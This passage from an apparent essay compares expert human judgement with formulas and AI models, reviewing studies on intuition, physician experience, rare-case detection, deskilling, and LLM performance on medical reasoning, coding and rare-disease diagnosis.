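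Grove and Meehl distinguish formal prediction, which uses an equation, graph or actuarial table, from informal prediction, which a person makes in their head. Psychologists call the informal method "clinical", even outside a clinic. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that had tested both methods on human health and behaviour. On average, the formal methods were about 10% more accurate.

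*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports results from 136 studies comparing formal methods with human judges. The formal method did better in 63, the human judges did better in 8, and neither did clearly better in 65. Grove's team found that the advantage of formulas held regardless of how experienced the judges were, which is evidence against the idea that long service closes the gap.

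The judges also did relatively worse when they had material from interviews. This seems to conflict with the results from the small-business lender described earlier, whose officers added the most profit when a decision drew on soft information. But those officers started from an AI recommendation and did not have to weigh everything themselves. People may be better at noticing a fact than at deciding how much it should count.

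Much of the human disadvantage comes from inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model contained no knowledge that its clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same case.

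Goldberg's clinicians saw only test scores, so they could not have noticed a decisive fact outside the formula, such as a broken leg. This objection applies less to Meehl's original review of roughly 20 studies. The formulas in those studies used only part of the information available to the clinicians and still did better in almost every case. If clinicians had been good at spotting decisive facts outside the formula, their extra information should have helped them more than it did.

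None of these comparisons establishes how well people handle edge cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a researcher who scored only overall accuracy would have found the model clearly better and missed its weakness on the unusual cases. The 136 studies also tested twentieth-century formulas, which could not read a doctor's note. The evidence against unaided human judgement is strong for routine decisions, however, and Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should take over work such as personal loans.

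### When experience becomes skill

Klein had spent much of his career studying impressive experts such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent his documenting mistakes. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. In their view, people develop trustworthy intuition only if visible signs in their work reliably indicate what is going on and they can learn to read those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

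Fire commanders meet these conditions fairly well. A burning building gives signs before it collapses, and the commander finds out within minutes whether he read them correctly. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads, and changed it if they saw a problem. They rarely compared options. Forecasters of distant political events do not meet the conditions. Despite their education and experience, the experts in Philip Tetlock's long study predicted such events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

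Nurses provide the best evidence that experienced staff know things nobody has written down. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and listed the signs the nurses had used. Some of these signs had never appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A system trained on the literature of the time would have missed the unpublished signs, and one trained on adult patients might have treated some signs of infection in babies as evidence against it.

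The nurses' knowledge was unrecorded, but the infections were not rare. Nurses in intensive care see many sick babies, and laboratory tests soon show whether they were right. Their case supports the claim that senior staff know more than the files contain, but not that they learn to handle events they meet once in five years. The experienced nurses' advantage also shrank after researchers wrote down the signs and turned them into a training programme for new nurses.

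Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Lenders have a milder version of this problem, because they never learn how the loans they refused would have turned out.

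### Learning from four cases

Rare cases fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions poorly, because even a senior officer sees too few of them to reliably tell a good risk from a borrower who is as likely to default as to repay. The officer in the earlier calculation could expect to meet a one-in-10,000 case only four times in her career. If 75% of borrowers of some unusual kind repay, there is a 26% chance that no more than two of her four will, which would give her no sign that most such borrowers repay. If only half repay, there is still a 31% chance that at least three of her four will.

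People learn from some rare cases more quickly than that. One broken leg is enough to learn from because the cause is obvious. Skill from ordinary cases can also carry over when a rare case combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, as when a fire behaves normally in an odd building. People can also learn from others' cases. Kahneman and Klein say fire commanders had imagined many more fires than they fought, through years of thinking and talking about them. But they also give the example of a skyscraper whose steel had lost its heat shielding, fought by firefighters who had never had the chance to learn how such a building fails.

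Experts' skill also varies between tasks within the same job. Auditors can be good with figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical. Experts often do not know where their skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide because they can feel as sure of a bad hunch as of a good one.

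Klein makes a more promising suggestion, that one mark of real expertise is the ability to recognise when a case is odd. He gives the example of physicians who sense that a patient fits no familiar category and start looking for the true diagnosis. An officer could learn to do this from her 40,000 ordinary files, without having met the odd one before. If Klein is right, long experience may help more in deciding which cases need extra work than in knowing the answers to them. But his view rests mainly on descriptions of good physicians, which leave out the patients whose oddity nobody noticed.

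Rare cases are difficult for algorithms too. Kahneman and Klein say that building an algorithm requires a body of similar past cases and some assurance that changing conditions will not make it obsolete. An unprecedented case meets neither requirement, so the failure of human intuition on such cases is no reason to trust an algorithm with them.

### Long-serving doctors

Medicine has the most research on whether professionals improve with years of service. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles containing 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with their age or years in practice.

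| As years in practice increased, performance was | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 32 |
| Worse on some measures, unchanged on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| Unchanged | 13 |
| Better on some measures, unchanged on others | 1 |
| Better on every measure | 1 |

All 12 evaluations of medical knowledge found that longer-serving doctors knew less. In one of them, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as preventive lidocaine. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their methods during training and do not update them regularly.

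This seriously challenges the idea that more years of practice mean better care, but it is weaker evidence about edge cases. Of the 62 evaluations, 43 measured whether doctors followed accepted standards of care, and only 7 measured what happened to patients. A doctor who rightly departed from the guideline for an unusual patient would have scored lower for doing so. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that longer-serving doctors might be better at diagnosis or at judging complex cases, and that nobody had rigorously assessed either possibility.

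The review also cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a different generation. Doctors who qualified in 1965 had worked for longer than those who qualified in 1995, but they had also been taught different things in medical school. Younger doctors trained in evidence-based medicine may not fall behind in the same way. Researchers would have to follow the same doctors for decades to find out, which Choudhry and colleagues consider impractical.

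Patient deaths are a better measure of a doctor's judgement than adherence to guidelines, because a doctor who rightly departs from a guideline gets credit for it. In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) examined 736,537 hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 and over, handled by 18,854 hospitalists (physicians who specialise in hospital care). According to the paper, work schedules determined which physician a patient got, which makes it less likely that the older physicians simply had sicker patients. The researchers also compared physicians within the same hospital.

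After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their physician was under 40, compared with 12.1% when the physician was 60 or over. If the difference was causal, the younger group would save one extra life for every 77 patients. However, Clinical Edge's *Does Physician Age Impact Elderly Patient Outcomes?* reports no such pattern among physicians who treated large numbers of patients. This suggests that recent practice may matter more than age, though busy physicians may differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

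Age is a rough measure of experience here. Hospital medicine became a distinct specialty in the United States in the 1990s, so a hospitalist of 60 had probably spent much of her career on other work. The averages could also hide an advantage on unusual patients. Suppose 1% of patients are edge cases and older physicians cut deaths among them from 40% to 20%. That would lower overall mortality by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the 1.3-point difference in the other direction.

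In surgery, by contrast, Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) found that older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, though the differences in deaths from the operation itself were inconsistent and often insignificant. Their review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, covered 17 observational studies and about 7.3 million patients. It included only three studies of non-surgical care, in which younger physicians' patients did better. An earlier review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, also found safer care from experienced physicians, particularly in surgery, but no clear link between experience and quality overall.

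Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this. A surgeon sees a bleeding vessel at once, whereas a physician who adjusts a drug may never hear how the patient did. But hospitals also stop assigning operations to surgeons who do them badly, so the older surgeons in these studies are partly those who were good enough to keep operating. Heybati and colleagues rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias. A bank or an employer should be cautious about applying the surgical result to its own staff, who get feedback more like the physician's.

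### Missing what rarely appears

People who seldom find what they are looking for become more inclined to decide that it isn't there, so they can miss a rare problem even when they know exactly what it looks like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

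Training does not remove the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 images, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists therefore had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed in their ordinary work.

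This matters for staff who check an AI system's output, because errors become easier to miss as the system improves and makes fewer of them. If the number of files with errors falls from 30 in 1,000 to 3, a reviewer encounters one about every 333 files instead of every 33. She may then catch a smaller share of the errors, although there are fewer in total.

These experiments tested people searching images, so they do not measure how large the effect would be for office staff reading loan files. An odd income statement may be easier to notice than a faint shadow on a mammogram. Searchers who expect few targets also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the effect is a sensible response to rarity. Meehl's over-eager clinicians made the opposite mistake of seeing too many exceptions. People can make that mistake when a case is easy to explain with a story, and can still miss exceptions when they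 are working through a long queue.

### Losing a skill

Even genuine skill may fade once a system does part of the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The centres still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

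In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the loss, if real, affected senior staff and happened quickly. One explanation is that they had come to wait for the system's marker and searched less actively without it.

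The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Workload is one possible cause, because hurried doctors find fewer growths and the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the original rate. A general loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain that, but heavier workloads or healthier patients might.

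Adenomas are also common, so the study covers a routine task and doesn't show what happens to doctors' judgement of unusual cases. Three months is too short to show whether the skill would keep declining or come back with practice. A stronger test would randomise doctors to use AI or not, then periodically assess all of them without it. Until someone runs that trial, the Polish result is a good reason for organisations to measure their staff's unaided performance, but weak evidence of how much skill those staff will lose.

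### Fewer beginners

An organisation can also lose experience by not hiring the people who would have acquired it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported in an August 2026 update that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find widespread displacement of workers. If AI caused the gap, it fits Daníelsson's warning about the loss of junior roles.

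Remote work may explain more of the fall than AI does. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can also be done from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to teach them. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, found that software engineers received more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that junior staff benefited most. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still found a gap after leaving out jobs suited to remote work. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this result does not show how much of the fall each cause produced.

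Payroll records show how many young people have jobs, but not what they learn. We cannot tell from them whether the beginners who were not hired would have become good judges of unusual cases, or whether they are gaining similar experience elsewhere. The effect on senior staff would also take a long time to appear. A bank that hires fewer beginners in 2026 will have fewer officers with twenty years' experience in 2046, and by then the work may have changed completely.

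The beginners who do get jobs may learn from a different mix of cases. A junior loan officer might once have decided 2,000 files a year, including 20 edge cases. If a system settles 1,800 of them and refers 200, including 16 of the edge cases, he still sees 80% of the edge cases while handling a tenth of the files. He might even learn about edge cases faster, but he has far fewer ordinary files from which to learn what is normal, and Klein's experts recognise an odd case partly by knowing what is typical. An office could reduce this problem by having him decide some routine files before he sees the system's answer, and by telling him later how those loans turned out.

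## Experiments comparing AI with junior and senior professionals

A test can show whether an AI system performs more like a junior or a senior professional only if senior people do better on it than junior ones, and on many professional tests they don't. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* compared nine language models with physicians on 50 questions about breast cancer care. The physicians were residents (still training in a specialty), fellows (training further in part of one), and attending physicians (fully trained and supervising the others). OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.92 points a question, significantly more than any of the three groups. Residents and attendings both averaged 2.64 and fellows 2.44, with no significant differences among them, so we cannot tell from these scores whether GPT-4o resembles a junior doctor or a senior one.

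### A test on which experience shows

Medical educators have a test on which experienced doctors usually score higher than less experienced ones. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes it as a way to assess reasoning in ambiguous situations. The candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learns one more fact and judges how it affects the likelihood of that diagnosis. The score depends on how closely these judgements match those of a panel of experts.

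In an invented example, a 60-year-old woman suddenly becomes short of breath, and her doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung. He then learns that she took a long flight three days ago. The candidate rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot on a five-point scale, from "much less likely" to "much more likely". If the doctor had instead learned that she had her tonsils out as a child, the sensible answer would be the middle option, no change.

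The usual scoring method gives 1 point for the panel's most popular answer. Any other answer earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. With a panel of ten, the flight question might be scored as follows.

| Answer | Panellists who chose it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| Less likely | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 1 | 0.17 |
| More likely | 6 | 1 |
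| Much more likely | 3 | 0.5 |

Scores on these tests tend to rise with training. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave one to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and qualified radiation oncologists 76.7. Most of the gain came before the end of specialist training, and the difference between residents and specialists was small compared with the spread within each group. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen resident would outscore a randomly chosen specialist nearly a third of the time.

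McCoy and colleagues used this kind of test on AI in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025). They collected 750 questions from ten sets written in several countries and specialties. Nine of the sets had never been released, so the models were unlikely to have simply memorised the answers. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, each of whom had taken only one of the sets.

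The study's published version covers ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's summary of the results, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* GPT-4o scored 63.9%, OpenAI's o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the sets but fell short of senior residents and attendings. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI performs like a capable junior on a task close to what people mean by judgement.

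The kind of mistake the models made is at least as informative as their scores. About 30% of the questions contained a red herring, an irrelevant fact like the tonsils. In The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy explains that experienced clinicians ignored these facts, while the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering were especially prone to this error, and they also overused the two extreme answers. Meehl's over-eager clinicians made the same mistake when they saw broken legs that were not there. A loan system with this tendency might count a borrower's change of address as a risk.

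Treating red herrings as significant could account for much of the gap. If a model scores 60% overall and treats 90% of red herrings as significant, earning an average of 0.2 points each time, it would score about 28% on the red herrings and about 74% on the other questions. The 0.2 is a guess, but the calculation suggests that the models may have been much closer to senior doctors on questions where the new fact did matter. If so, developers might close much of the gap by correcting this one fault, without giving models the equivalent of twenty years of practice.

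### What agreement with a panel measures

The scoring method favours typical expert opinion. In the flight example, the three panellists who answered "much more likely" would get half a point each, even if later research proved them right. A doctor whose answers varied as the panel's did would average about 77% on that question, while someone who always guessed the most popular answer would get 100%, outscoring the average panellist. The gap between a model's 67.8% and full marks therefore overstates how far the model falls below an actual specialist.

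The method also gives attending physicians an advantage, because the panels consist of people like them. They can give their own opinions, while junior doctors and models have to predict what senior doctors think. Senior doctors often agree because they are right, so the result isn't circular. But the test cannot detect mistakes they share, such as the preference for outdated heart-attack treatments that persisted among older doctors in Choudhry and colleagues' review.

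The scoring has the same weakness in edge cases. If most of the panel applies the normal pattern to an unusual patient, a doctor who spots the exception loses marks. A high score shows that someone weighs new facts as experienced colleagues usually do. That skill is valuable, and is part of what a new hire lacks, but a high score is not evidence that someone will be right when the usual judgement is wrong.

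Models may also lose marks for how they use the scale. A model that agrees the flight matters but answers "much more likely" gets half a point, even though its opinion differs from the majority's only in strength. In a clinic, the two answers might lead to the same scan. But the penalty has some justification, because overconfidence matters when a system has to decide whether to refer a case to a person.

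### Seventy-six emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. The study used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. At three points in each patient's stay, OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine were given the record and could list up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attendings scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever tell.

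The table shows how many of the 76 lists included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

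The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At admission, it led the better physician by only two patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the most important finding was that the model worked on the messy records of a real emergency department. Earlier studies had mostly used tidied-up written cases.

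Two physicians are too few to represent a profession. Their results at admission differed by seven patients, so a different pair might have narrowed or widened the model's lead. Both were internists working only from text, whereas an emergency physician at the bedside would have seen how ill the patient looked and heard how she was breathing. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment left out such signs, and that emergency decisions often depend less on the exact diagnosis than on who needs treatment first and where to send them.

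Random selection makes the sample representative of ordinary work, but 76 patients are too few to test how the model handles edge cases. The study therefore shows that a model can match senior doctors on typical patients, which critics of delegation largely concede. Studies of rare diseases test performance on unusual patients more directly.

The same paper reports experiments with written cases, mostly using the earlier o1-preview. In one, doctors and models wrote up their reasoning about 20 virtual patients at four stages, and two physicians graded each write-up on a ten-point scale. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attendings and 16 of 72 for the more junior residents. But the scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, and language models are very good at producing complete, orderly prose. The model was not significantly better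 than attendings or residents at including dangerous diagnoses on the initial list, which is more important.

### How both results can hold

The two studies share several researchers, including McCoy, and both tested o1-preview, although the emergency comparison used the full o1. Their results probably differ mainly because the emergency study gave credit for a list that contained the right diagnosis, while the script concordance study gave credit for reacting to one new fact as an expert panel would.

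A model could do well in the emergency study and badly on a script concordance test, as the case of the breathless woman shows. It might give weight to an irrelevant mention of a new cat and move an allergy up to second place on its list of diagnoses. It would still get full credit in the emergency study as long as a clot stayed in the top five, but it might get no credit on a script concordance question about the cat.

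The standard used to judge answers also matters. Another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments compared o1-preview and GPT-4 with 553 practitioners who had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The task resembles script concordance testing, except that an expert panel had set the correct answers from published evidence instead of voting on each question. The practitioners' estimates varied much more widely than o1-preview's. Overall, o1-preview performed about as well as GPT-4, and it did clearly better than both GPT-4 and the practitioners on one heart-disease question. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI system is wrong whenever it disagrees with experienced staff.

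Generous grading may also have inflated the models' scores. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to grade answers the way physicians do. They then used it to test how much of a case GPT-5 needed to read. On 50 difficult published cases, all newer than its training data, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten 42% of the time after reading about 40 words of a case, which typically runs to more than 1,000. The figure fell to 14% when they counted only the first three diagnoses, and to 12% when they counted only the first.

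Nobody can work through a difficult case from 40 words, so much of that 42% must come from knowing which diseases journals tend to write about and which ones fit a patient's age and first complaint. Doctors make such guesses too, and a well-informed guess is useful at triage. But scoring a long list rewards breadth, so a doctor who writes down only the two diagnoses she considers likely can score lower than a system that fills every line. The emergency study's limit of five diagnoses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

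The follow-up also cast doubt on one of o1-preview's largest leads over physicians. On questions about what to do next for a patient, the model had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-5 could earn at least 80% of the marks on four of five such questions from only the first 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) of the case. They suspect that the questions gave away key details or that the marking schemes rewarded good guesses.

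When the automated grader re-scored the emergency cases, o1 performed on par with the physicians at each stage, rather than ahead of them. This result is slightly weaker than the one in *Science* and perhaps safer to rely on. However, it isn't an independent check, because the grader had learned from physicians' scores in the earlier studies and would reproduce any leniency in them.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that models do worst when information is scarce, which seems to contradict the triage result. They took 21 models through 29 written cases step by step. Medical Economics reports that the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The two studies may be compatible, because a list can contain the right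 diagnosis, which is enough to pass the emergency study's test, and still omit others that a careful doctor would want to rule out. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* concludes that a physician should stay involved.

The stricter measures seem more relevant to delegation. An adviser can list five possibilities and let someone else choose, but a system that decides the case has to act on one. If it reacts to every irrelevant detail, it will order needless tests or refuse creditworthy borrowers. On this evidence, the models were already useful as second opinions for senior doctors but not yet fit to replace them.

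All of the models in the two main studies are now out of date, and newer ones may have overcome the red-herring problem. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, included the 750 script concordance questions in a set of 30 medical tests and ran 61 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But they rank models mainly by how often each one outscores the others across many tests, and we can't tell from a model's rank whether it does better than senior doctors. Updating McCoy and colleagues' conclusion would require comparing the newer models' answers with those of the original students, residents and attendings, one question set at a time.

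### Programmers who know the code

The comparisons in medicine mostly concern general skill, but a senior employee also knows her own workplace. The two are easier to separate in software, because an expert programmer may not know a particular codebase. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Those times come from skilled people, but METR states that these people represent workers without prior context, such as new hires. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a capable newcomer five hours.

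Familiarity with the code makes a large difference to how long a task takes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a code repository, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. At that rate, five hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between about 17 minutes and an hour. The comparison covered only a few problems in METR's own code, so the ratios may be very different elsewhere.

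The contractors were not necessarily junior. Some may have been better programmers than the maintainers, but they did not know why someone had written a function in an odd way or which other parts of the program depended on it. Much of this knowledge is unrecorded, like what the bank officer knew about the boatyard. People acquire it by spending time in one particular place, so a senior hire from another company would lack it too. Time horizons have grown a great deal since 2025, but they still describe tasks as a newcomer would do them, so a longer horizon does not show that a model has caught up with a maintainer.

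A maintainer may also reject a model's code even if it passes every automatic test. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of its changes was ready to use without further work. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code, which are less serious than a program that doesn't work.

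METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger review, in which maintainers judged AI-written changes to their own projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. That estimate accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they approved only about two-thirds of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a new programmer would.

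These rejections support the new-hire comparison better than most of the medical evidence does, because maintainers apply unwritten standards that tests don't cover. But the models in the review date from 2024 and 2025, and a rejected change is not an edge case. A team could also write down many of its preferences in an afternoon and give them to the system, although it would probably leave out the ones that seemed obvious.

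### Passing on what experienced agents do

An AI system can also pass experienced people's methods on to newcomers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from records of past conversations, especially those of the best agents. During chats with customers, it suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

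Agents with access to the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' service and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' service and no assistant. In this job the system performed above the level of a new hire because it passed on habits copied from the most experienced agents, which newcomers had not yet had time to learn.

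The researchers also compared common problems with rare ones. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the company's records for the system to learn from. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about exposure. The assistant saved less time on the rarest problems, where the system also had little to learn from.

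Call-centre agents count as experienced after months, so they differ greatly from bank staff with twenty years in the job. The agents also chose the final reply themselves, so the study tested AI advice rather than full delegation. The company introduced the assistant in stages instead of assigning it at random, although the researchers compared agents who had it with those still waiting.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that randomly assigned customer service agents access to an AI assistant. The assistant diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions. It made agents faster and improved the ratings customers gave them, but had no clear effect on how often customers came back for further help, which is the closest of the three measures to whether the agent had solved the problem. The higher ratings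 may therefore partly reflect how the conversation felt.

In the software company, agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains when it was temporarily unavailable, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The Polish endoscopists, however, found fewer growths without AI after working with it than they had before. This may be because the agents read complete examples of good answers, which they could remember, while a marker on a screen shows a doctor only where to look this time.

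Brynjolfsson and colleagues also raise a long-term concern. The system depends on skilled agents to find good answers to new problems, but those agents gain little from using it and may come to accept its suggestions instead of working out better ones. The company would then have fewer fresh examples for training the next version, and would first notice the shortage when customers reported a fault that nobody had seen before.

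## Tests of AI on rare and unfamiliar cases

The software company's AI assistant saved less time on the rarest problems than on moderately rare ones, but few workplace studies include enough unusual cases to test this further. Medicine has better evidence because it has thousands of diseases that most doctors never see. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, count more than 7,000 rare diseases, each affecting fewer than one person in 2,000. Together they affect over 300 million people, who often wait more than five years for a diagnosis. A patient whose disease is described in the medical literature is a recorded rare case, but she is still an edge case for most doctors because her symptoms usually suggest a more common disease.

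### A system that searches for rare diseases

Zhao's team built DeepRare, in which a language model directs more than 40 specialised tools and searches. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. The system accepts a patient's details as a doctor's notes, standard terms for signs and symptoms, or genetic data. It converts notes into the standard terms, then looks for journal articles, guidelines and similar past patients, and uses them to draft a list of possible diseases. It then searches for evidence for and against each disease. If it rules them all out, it goes back and collects more information. It produces a ranked list of diseases with references. A conscientious junior doctor could follow the same steps, but far more slowly.

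Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five physicians who had each worked on rare diseases for at least ten years. DeepRare and the physicians got the same lists of symptoms, taken from outpatient notes at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but not AI. The results cover 163 patients.

| | DeepRare | Average of the five physicians |
|---|---|---|
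| Right disease listed first | 64.4% | 54.6% |
| Right disease among the first five | 78.5% | 65.6% |

The physicians were senior in the relevant field, so this is strong evidence against comparing AI to a new hire on recorded rare cases. The top row gives the fairer comparison, because physicians could name fewer than five diseases when they felt sure.

The researchers started with 200 patients but dropped 37 because the physicians thought the notes contained too little information. Clinics have such patients too, but doctors there can ask more questions. The physicians in the study couldn't question or see the patients, so a geneticist who would recognise a syndrome from a child's face couldn't use that skill with a list of terms. The team that built the system also ran the comparison, using patients from a hospital where some of its members work.

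Much of DeepRare's advantage comes from looking things up. GPT-4o alone put the right disease first in about 26% of cases across five public datasets, and in about 55% when it ran DeepRare's tools. DeepRare also benefits from a library of 67,795 solved cases, more than any physician could remember. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of 370 cases, DeepRare was right 39.5% of the time without the library and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it.

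The results also depend heavily on where the cases come from. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 78% of 40 cases from research papers, but in only 29% of 1,875 records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Published cases tend to be typical and well documented. A hospital that adopts such a system should probably expect results closer to 29%, although we don't know how well physicians would have done on the same records.

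DeepRare's failures rarely come from a lack of knowledge. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from its first five suggestions. In 41% of them, the system reasoned in a sensible order but weighed the symptoms badly, for example by giving too much weight to a common antibody result and too little to a very low enzyme level. In another 38.5%, it chose a close mimic of the true disease, which symptoms alone may not be enough to rule out. Only 5% involved a factual error or a misuse of the evidence it had found. The weighing errors resemble the models' trouble with red herrings in script concordance tests. They give the objection some support, because in these cases the system had some of a newcomer's difficulty in telling which facts matter, despite its greater knowledge.

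More than 600 medical institutions had registered to use DeepRare by February 2026, according to The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases*. The article also states that physicians endorsed the system's reasoning 95.4% of the time, but that figure is the share of its references that specialists judged reliable and relevant. A diagnosis can be wrong even if its references meet that standard.

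### Which doctors the suggestions help

Unpublished records make a better test, because a model cannot have read them in training. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the diagnoses from 158 admission records from a hospital in Chengdu and asked seven models to list the ten most likely diseases for each patient. Every patient had one of nine rare blood diseases. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, listing the right disease for 70.3% of patients.

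All seven models did badly on the same four diseases. Those four have far fewer publications than most of the others, as one would expect if models get their experience from text. But the models did especially well on acquired haemophilia, which also has few publications. The records of the four difficult diseases also contained fewer telltale words, so a doctor would have had less to go on too. The hospital's own doctors had tended to struggle with the patients the models got wrong. This limits how much a model and a doctor can help by checking each other, although in some cases one was right and the other badly wrong.

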